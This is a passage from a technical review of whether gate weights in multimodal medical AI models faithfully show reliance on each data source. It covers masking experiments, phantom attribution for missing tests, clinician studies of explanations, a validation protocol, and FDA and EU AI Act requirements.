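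Hooman and colleagues interpret such increases as the model redistributing its reliance, for example towards structured data when notes are missing, but this cannot be right for the activations. The model computes each activation from the route's own vector, and the four remaining routes contain nothing from the notes, so hiding the notes leaves their activations unchanged. They appear to rise only because the researchers normalised the activations across routes before comparing them. The coefficients could respond if the model recalculated them after masking, but the paper describes only rescaling. To show a response, the researchers would have to compare the ratios between the remaining routes' coefficients before and after masking.

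### What masking did to the intensive-care predictions

The changes in performance are more informative than the changes in weights. The table gives the AUC of the same trained model with different data available.

| Data available | Mortality | 25 conditions (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Notes | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Structured data and notes | 0.74 | 0.71 |
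| Structured data and X-rays | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.78 |

For mortality, the model did slightly better with structured data alone than with structured data and notes, and clearly better than with structured data and X-rays. The first difference (0.76 against 0.74) may be noise, because each value has a reported spread of about 0.02. The second is harder to attribute to noise. Adding X-rays can't remove information from laboratory values, so the likely cause is that the model was trained only on complete records and handles some incomplete ones badly. Hooman and colleagues see strong synergy between structured data and notes, but the mortality results do not support this, since the pair did no better than structured data alone.

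The most striking result was for acute cerebrovascular disease, mainly strokes, which 7 per cent of patients had. The F-score was 0.61 with all data, 0.60 without X-rays and 0.12 without notes. Labelling every patient as having the condition would give 0.13, so the model was of no practical use for this diagnosis without notes. With complete data, 40 per cent of the effective weight was on the route for X-rays updated with notes. Hiding the X-rays switched that route off but hardly changed the F-score, so the route's large weight did not mean that the model's performance depended on having both X-rays and notes.

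Hooman and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut, in which particular words in the notes happen to correlate with features of the X-rays. The results show that the model needs the notes to detect this condition, but not that it uses them improperly. One would expect the evidence of a stroke to be in the notes, because a chest X-ray does not show the brain and the structured data capture little about a stroke beyond its effect on consciousness and vital signs. The notes also include radiology reports, which could describe a stroke seen on a head scan. The researchers excluded discharge summaries because these contain the diagnoses, but other notes from a full stay may contain them too. A model that repeats a recorded diagnosis is of little use as an early warning, but the correlation it uses is not spurious.

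Unfamiliar input could also explain part of the fall. If masking lowers all the predicted probabilities, few patients reach the cut-off for a rare condition, and the F-score drops even if the model still ranks patients fairly well. The AUC for this condition alone would help to show whether this happened. To test for a shortcut, researchers would need to remove suspected words from the notes or try the model at a hospital where staff write notes differently.

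The pattern is also less unusual than the paper suggests. For disorders of the heart's electrical conduction, the F-score fell from 0.57 to 0.51 without X-rays and to 0.29 without notes. Hooman and colleagues don't discuss this reliance on notes as a possible shortcut, and it is hard to see in the average for cardiovascular conditions, which fell only from 0.54 to 0.46 without notes.

The researchers conclude that the masking experiments validate the routing weights as measures of reliance. Some results fit this conclusion, such as the 22.5 per cent fall in the average F-score for respiratory conditions without X-rays, but others are harder to reconcile with it. Structured data had 22 per cent of the weight for metabolic conditions and 32 per cent for complications of medical care. If weight meant reliance, predictions for complications should have depended less on the other modalities. Instead,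 the F-score for complications fell by 8.7 per cent without X-rays and 6.5 per cent without notes, while the score for metabolic conditions fell by only 1.9 per cent in each case. They attribute this to poor integration of the modalities, but the weights may simply not measure reliance. They also show weights for three individual patients without reporting how masking changed those patients' predictions.

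### Credit for tests that were never done

Kamalov measured phantom attribution, the credit that an explanation gives to a missing modality. The study used 307 participants with complete data, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid each of the 15 possible combinations of four modalities (MRI, PET, spinal fluid and genotype) and always kept cognitive scores and demographic data. Restoring a hidden modality then showed how it would have affected the prediction.

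The study measures Shapley values, not gate weights, and its model is a small transformer with no gate over experts. Phantom attribution is the share of total credit, ignoring signs, that goes to the hidden modalities. The table gives averages over the 15 patterns, using a sample of training participants as the reference.

| What replaces the missing modality | Phantom attribution | AUC |
|---|---|---|
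| Training-set average | 17.8% | 0.881 |
| Several statistical estimates from the other data | 22.6% | 0.892 |
| Average plus a signal that the data are missing | 11.7% | 0.897 |
| Learned placeholder | 13.5% | 0.893 |
| Nothing (the model skips the modality) | 13.1% | 0.895 |

The differences among the last three rows were not statistically significant. With all four modalities hidden, phantom attribution rose to between 28 and 45 per cent. An even split across the six modalities would have given the four missing ones 67 per cent, so the model gave the two available modalities more than an even share. When only one modality was missing, phantom attribution was highest for PET.

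Kamalov expected little phantom attribution when the model skips a missing modality, because there is no invented value to receive credit. But a model can also respond to a test's absence. If doctors order PET scans mainly for certain patients, the absence of a scan is informative. The study could not separate this effect from credit for invented values.

### How phantom credit reaches written reports

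Kamalov also had four language models turn the tables of credit into short reports for memory clinic physicians. The models wrote 51,200 reports on 40 participants, with different modalities hidden. When the prompt did not name the missing modalities, the three open-weight models reported only 48 per cent of them as missing. Naming them in the prompt raised this to 88 per cent, and the share of claims that cited a missing modality as evidence fell from 2.1 to 0.09 per cent.

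According to the paper, the odds of such a claim doubled when phantom attribution went from none of the credit to all of it. The best and worst rows of the table differ by 0.11, which would raise the odds by only about 8 per cent. Each additional missing modality multiplied the odds by 2.4. The number of missing tests, and whether the prompt names them, therefore mattered much more than the choice among the five treatments.

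The reports were least reliable about which test to do next. Restoring PET changed the predicted probability by at least 0.10 in 26 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on the treatment. But the open-weight models' statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were right only 27 to 41 per cent of the time. A table of credit doesn't show whether it would. Some reports stated that a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, but that contribution came from the stand-in. Checking each statement against the restored data, and prompting the model to revise it if necessary, raised accuracy to 69 per cent for the open-weight models and 99.9 per cent for a proprietary one.

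Prompts that ask which tests are missing can also cause errors. When every modality was available, 3 per cent of the open-weight models' reports listed one as missing. This never happened with a template that had a separate field for missing data, which the model could fill with "none".

### Applying the test to a gate

The same procedure works for a gated model. The tester takes complete records, hides each combination of modalities in turn, and adds up the weight the gate gives to the hidden ones. This phantom weight would be above zero in TMO-Net+ and exactly zero in SimMLM. A zero confirms only that the mask works, because the other weights may still depend on the stand-in or on the absence of the test.

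For a masked gate, the tester should therefore also compare the remaining weights with those rescaling alone would produce. Without PET, rescaling gives the 71-year-old weights of 0.86 for MRI and 0.14 for clinical data, and a score of −0.26. If the gate instead gives weights of 0.70 and 0.30, her score is 0.70 × 0.2 − 0.30 × 3.0 = −0.76, a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.44. Of the total fall in her score from 0.42, rescaling accounts for 0.68 and the gate's response to the missing scan for 0.50.

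Patients who lack a PET scan may differ in other ways from those who have one, so hiding a test is not quite equivalent to never having done it. Kamalov found that the language models behaved similarly in both situations, but that check covered the reports, not the prediction model. A tester can at least compare the gate's weights for patients who really lack a scan with its weights for similar patients whose scan is hidden.

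Before showing weights for an incomplete record, a tester should run these checks:

1. Find out what replaces the missing data at the gate and at the expert. Change the stand-in value and see whether any weight or the prediction moves.
2. Add up the weight on the missing modality, including experts or routes that combine it with others. If the total is above zero, the chart should not present it as evidence from that test.
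3. On complete records with the same modality hidden, compare the remaining weights with the rescaled ones. Describe the gate as responding to the gap only if their ratios change.
4. Measure performance for this particular combination of available data, and check whether the model saw such records in training.
5. Restore the hidden modality in those complete records and note how often the prediction changes by an amount that would matter to a doctor.
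6. If the model fills gaps with random draws, run the record several times and check that the weights stay nearly the same.

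## Reporting gate weights to clinicians and using them in validation

After a tester has collected the weights, the contributions and the effects of removing each modality, someone has to explain them to a clinician, and can describe the same numbers accurately or inaccurately.

### Two reports on the same patient

The 71-year-old's gate weights are again 0.6 for MRI, 0.3 for PET and 0.1 for clinical data. A report in the style of many published captions might read:

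> The model estimates a 60 per cent probability of Alzheimer's disease. It relied mainly on MRI (60 per cent), and less on PET (30 per cent) and clinical data (10 per cent). The MRI findings therefore support the diagnosis.

The first sentence correctly states the model's output. A doctor can take the 60 per cent at face value only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 60 in 100 patients with this estimate turn out to have the disease.

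The second sentence is wrong, because removing the MRI expert leaves the predicted diagnosis unchanged, while removing the PET expert reverses it. The third understates the influence of both PET and the clinical data, and omits that her good cognitive score counts against the disease. The fourth is unsupported, because a gate weight doesn't show which diagnosis the MRI favours, and the MRI expert's own output hardly favours either.

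An accurate report takes more space:

> The model estimates a 60 per cent probability of Alzheimer's disease, above the 50 per cent threshold at which it predicts the disease. It multiplied the scores from MRI, PET and clinical data by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but these weights are not shares of the prediction. With one source switched off and the other weights rescaled, the estimate is 68 per cent without MRI, 44 per cent without PET and 69 per cent without clinical data. The sources conflict, with PET counting for the disease and the clinical data against it. Replacing the patient's PET scan with a negative one lowers the estimate to 27 per cent, though other replacement scans may give different results. These figures describe how this model responds, not how accurate each test is.

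Item 1 needs only the output and the cut-off. Item 2 is accurate because each expert in this model receives one modality. It would not be accurate for the lymphoma model, which mixes the sources first.

Item 3 comes from a calculation on the experts' outputs and supports the claim that PET matters most to this prediction when the tester removes experts in this way. Item 4 comes from running the whole model on an altered record, and it shows only that this particular negative scan would have reversed the prediction. Item 5 follows from the signs of the contributions, which are the same whether the reference is even odds or the 20 per cent disease rate used earlier. Nothing in the report shows that the PET scan is right, because every item would be the same if the clinic had filed another patient's scan under her name.

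If the display has room for only one sentence, it should show how the estimate depends on the scan: "With a negative PET scan, this estimate would fall from 60 to 27 per cent." A doctor can act on that by checking the scan. The display can leave out the gate weights.

A fixed template is safer than a language model for writing such reports. In Kamalov's dementia study, 12 to 14 per cent of the open-weight language models' claims about available tests misstated the direction or relative importance of the test's effect. Checking the reports against the prediction model did not reduce these errors.

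### How explanations affect clinicians

None of the clinician studies described here tested gate weights. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. It lists 33 explanation methods, mostly kinds of heat map, and gate weights are not among them. The most similar method listed is attention maps, which two of the studies used.

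Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and trust rose in 24 of 33. But only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong, and just two of those found a benefit. In one of the others, clinicians agreed with the model 86 per cent of the time, even on deliberately misclassified cases. The evidence is also limited because the median study had only ten clinicians.

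In one of the stronger studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and when heat maps prompted the surgeons to change their answers, 31 per cent of the changes were wrong.

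A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) is the best-known trial of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

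| Clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0 per cent unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations made a difference of 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but even 7.2 points would not have offset the harm from the biased model. The fault was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This suggests that even a faithful display of gate weights may fail to alert a doctor to a bad prediction.

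A later trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested several kinds of explanation for a model's skin disease predictions on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians coped well with wrong advice and did best when shown only the prediction. The lay people deferred to the model, most of all when a language model explained the prediction. The two groups had different tasks, so expertise may not explain all of the difference between them. Users also deferred more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view.

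Medical students seem to be less resilient to AI misinformation than physicians are. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 students and found that misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain. Experienced physicians can be swayed too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. When the advice carried a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent without one, but resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent. A bar chart of gate weights could plausibly have the same effect, because it looks thorough whether or not the prediction is right.

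The format also matters. A 2026 trial by Spitzer and colleagues, summarised in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, found that radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, although familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Asking clinicians whether they like a display would not reveal any of this. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews in which cardiovascular staff praised charts of SHAP values, often because the charts matched their expectations, and one admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value is. Stated trust is also a poor guide. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings but still accepted half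 of them.

### Showing each source's verdict separately

The closest test of a modality-level display is a non-medical study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw a language model's overall advice. Half also saw the model's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 per cent of the time, both when these two assessments agreed and when they conflicted. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the overall advice was correct.

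| | Overall advice only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice, verdicts agree | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice, verdicts agree | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Followed correct advice, verdicts conflict | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice, verdicts conflict | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants took agreement as confirmation and ignored conflict. Their overall accuracy still rose by 2.2 percentage points (not a significant change), because the advice was usually right and they followed it more often. A trial that reported only accuracy could have made the display look modestly successful, although it made people worse at catching errors.

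The participants were not clinicians, and nobody told them what a conflict might mean. The separate verdicts also came from separate runs of the language model and were not terms in the overall advice, whereas experts' scores in a gated classifier are terms in its output. Still, the result suggests that printing the experts' separate probabilities in the 71-year-old's report may not make a neurologist look more closely, even though the experts disagree sharply. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and stating what the conflict implies for reliability. In a clinic, stating what it implies would require data on how often the model is wrong when its experts disagree.

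### Attributions that affect the prediction but look wrong to a reader

Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, tested explanations for faithfulness and plausibility. They used MIMIC-III, an older version of the intensive-care database described in the previous section, to predict death from a patient's first 48 hours of measurements and notes. One of their models combined the sources through a gate. They examined which words and measurements mattered within each source, but not the gate's weights.

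A test of faithfulness compared masking the 15 highest-ranked words in each note with masking 15 random words. Masking the ranked words lowered the AUC from 0.80 to 0.734, while masking random words lowered it only to 0.799. For the measurements, removing the 15 highest-ranked time points lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.585, but random removal also lowered it, to 0.632. The results therefore support the ranking of words clearly and the ranking of time points less clearly. The word test used a text-only model, so it does not show that the rankings are faithful for the gated model.

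To test plausibility, a final-year medical student marked the relevant passages in 200 cases. The overlap with the gated model's highlighted words was very low, with an F-score of 0.133. For example, the student marked "no melena" (no sign of bleeding in the gut) where the model highlighted only "melena". One student's markings are a weak standard, and implausible highlights are not necessarily unfaithful, because the model may really have relied on "melena" without the "no".

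### Explanation or validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual prediction, and that thorough validation is a better basis for trust. A heat map may show which part of a lung a model responded to, but not what it responded to there. Readers usually assume that the model responded to what a doctor would have noticed. A gate weight shows even less than a heat map, since it doesn't point to any part of the scan.

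The usual reply is that validation can miss faults that explanations expose. *Mask of Truth* describes how imaging models depend on irrelevant regions or on shortcuts in the training data, so their measured performance is too optimistic until someone tests them on outside data. If the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, the shortcut works for them too and the accuracy looks excellent. Examining what a model uses can also reveal faults in the data. Ravichandran and colleagues found that height and weight were often missing from the records and filled with default values. A model trained without height and weight did worse, although a medical expert considered them irrelevant to the outcome.

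The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different readers. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers and auditors, who look at many patients and have time to follow up a suspicion. With Jabbour's biased model, for example, a developer who saw bone density highlighted in many cases would probably have investigated, but clinicians who saw it highlighted in single cases still made the wrong diagnosis.

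Gate weights can help an auditor in the same way. Suppose the average weight on PET is 0.5 at one hospital and 0.2 at another with similar patients. The gate may be responding to a difference between scanners, so the auditor can exchange scans between the hospitals' records to get evidence of whether it is.

### A validation protocol

Validating a display should start with a written claim. For the memory clinic, the claim might be that when the display ranks one source as the most important for a patient, replacing that source changes the prediction more than replacing any other. This claim is specific enough to be proven false, and it is about the model rather than the disease.

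The checks below start with those that could make the later ones unnecessary. The thresholds are examples, not established standards.

| Check | Example threshold | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test accuracy and calibration at hospitals that supplied no training data | AUC of at least 0.80 at each hospital | Do not use the model. No display can make up for poor predictions. |
| 2. Replace each modality and see which experts respond | Each expert responds only to the modality it is named after | Remove the modality names from the weights. |
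| 3. Measure the spread of the weights and run mean-gate replacement | At least one patient in ten changes by 5 percentage points or more | Put the average weights in the manual and show none for individual patients. |
| 4. Hide each test in complete records | No weight on hidden tests, and no effect from the stand-in value | Show no weights for incomplete records. |
| 5. Compare the top-ranked source with measured reliance, using two kinds of reference input | They match in at least 90 per cent of patients | Test contributions in the same way. If these fail too, show only the measured effects. |
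| 6. Correlate each source's displayed value with reliance across patients | At least 0.7 for every source | Do not compare patients, as in "more than usual". |
| 7. Retrain with other seeds | Displayed values correlate at 0.8 or more between runs | Label the display as specific to this version of the model. |
| 8. Test clinicians with and without the display, including on wrong predictions | They catch wrong predictions at least as often with the display | Keep the display for developers and auditors. |

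For the 71-year-old, the gate weights fail check 5 and the contributions pass, because PET ranks first by both contribution and measured effect. One patient is not enough evidence to decide what to report, but if this pattern were common, the clinic should show contributions or measured effects instead of the weights.

The tester should fix the thresholds, the reference inputs and the patient groups before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester could find 84 per cent agreement and then set the threshold at 80, or keep whichever reference input gives the better figure. If the results of one round lead to a change in the display, the next round should use new patients.

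Results should be reported separately for each hospital and patient group. *Learning across diverse biomedical data modalities and cohorts* (Rajendran, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that hospitals often hold different kinds of data and that diagnostic models from one site often transfer badly to another. Useful groups for the memory clinic include patients without a PET scan, patients with borderline scans and patients who took the cognitive test in a second language. If validation fails for a group, the software should hide the gate weights for that group, even if the overall result is good.

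Match rates are less certain in small groups. If the top-ranked source matches measured reliance in 190 of 200 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 91 to 97 per cent, which is entirely above a threshold of 90 per cent. A hospital with 38 matches in 40 patients has the same match rate, but its interval runs from about 84 to 99 per cent. Because that interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive, and the display should stay off at that hospital until there are more data.

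In check 8, the researchers should separately count how often clinicians follow correct predictions and how often they catch wrong ones, since the used-car study shows that overall accuracy can hide a loss. They should also ask clinicians for a diagnosis before showing them anything, because seeing explanations early encourages clinicians to defer to the model.

Every model update, new scanner or change in how missing values are filled in requires new tests. Checks 1 to 6 can run automatically on stored patient data. The clinician test needs repeating when the display changes or the model starts making different kinds of mistakes.

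### What the FDA and the EU require

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not process or analyse medical images, and health professionals must be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. A model that analyses MRI and PET scans fails the first of these conditions, so no explanation would exempt it. The second matters for models that use only notes or laboratory values. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends meeting this condition with a plain-language account of the software's logic, data and validation. A chart of gate weights alone would fall well short of this recommendation.

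The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that the labelling of software that is a medical device describe the model's inputs and outputs, its known limitations, and its performance, including in relevant patient groups. The principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024 list a model's logic among the things to communicate "when available". Both documents are recommendations, and neither prescribes an explanation for each patient.

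The EU's AI Act is binding. Three of its articles bear on explanations:

- **Article 13** requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output.
- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily) and override the output.
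- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies to uses on the Act's own list of high-risk systems, which includes emergency triage. Most diagnostic models are high-risk for a different reason, because they are medical devices, so this right would not normally cover the 71-year-old's prediction.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, with most of the Act. However, it depends on how the high-risk rules classify systems, so its practical effect before those rules apply is uncertain.

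These are all transparency duties, which concern what information people receive and whether they can use it. None of them sets a test for whether an explanation matches the model's computation. A manufacturer could supply a clear chart of gate weights, with full instructions, without having measured how much the model relies on each data source. Ud Din and colleagues also argue that the evidence does not support the assumption behind such rules, that any explanation makes a system safer.

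Older rules may come closer to requiring explanations to be faithful to the model. Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation prohibits claims that could mislead users about a device's performance, and US law prohibits false or misleading labelling. A manufacturer that prints "relied mainly on MRI" when its own tests show that the prediction depends on PET could arguably break both rules.
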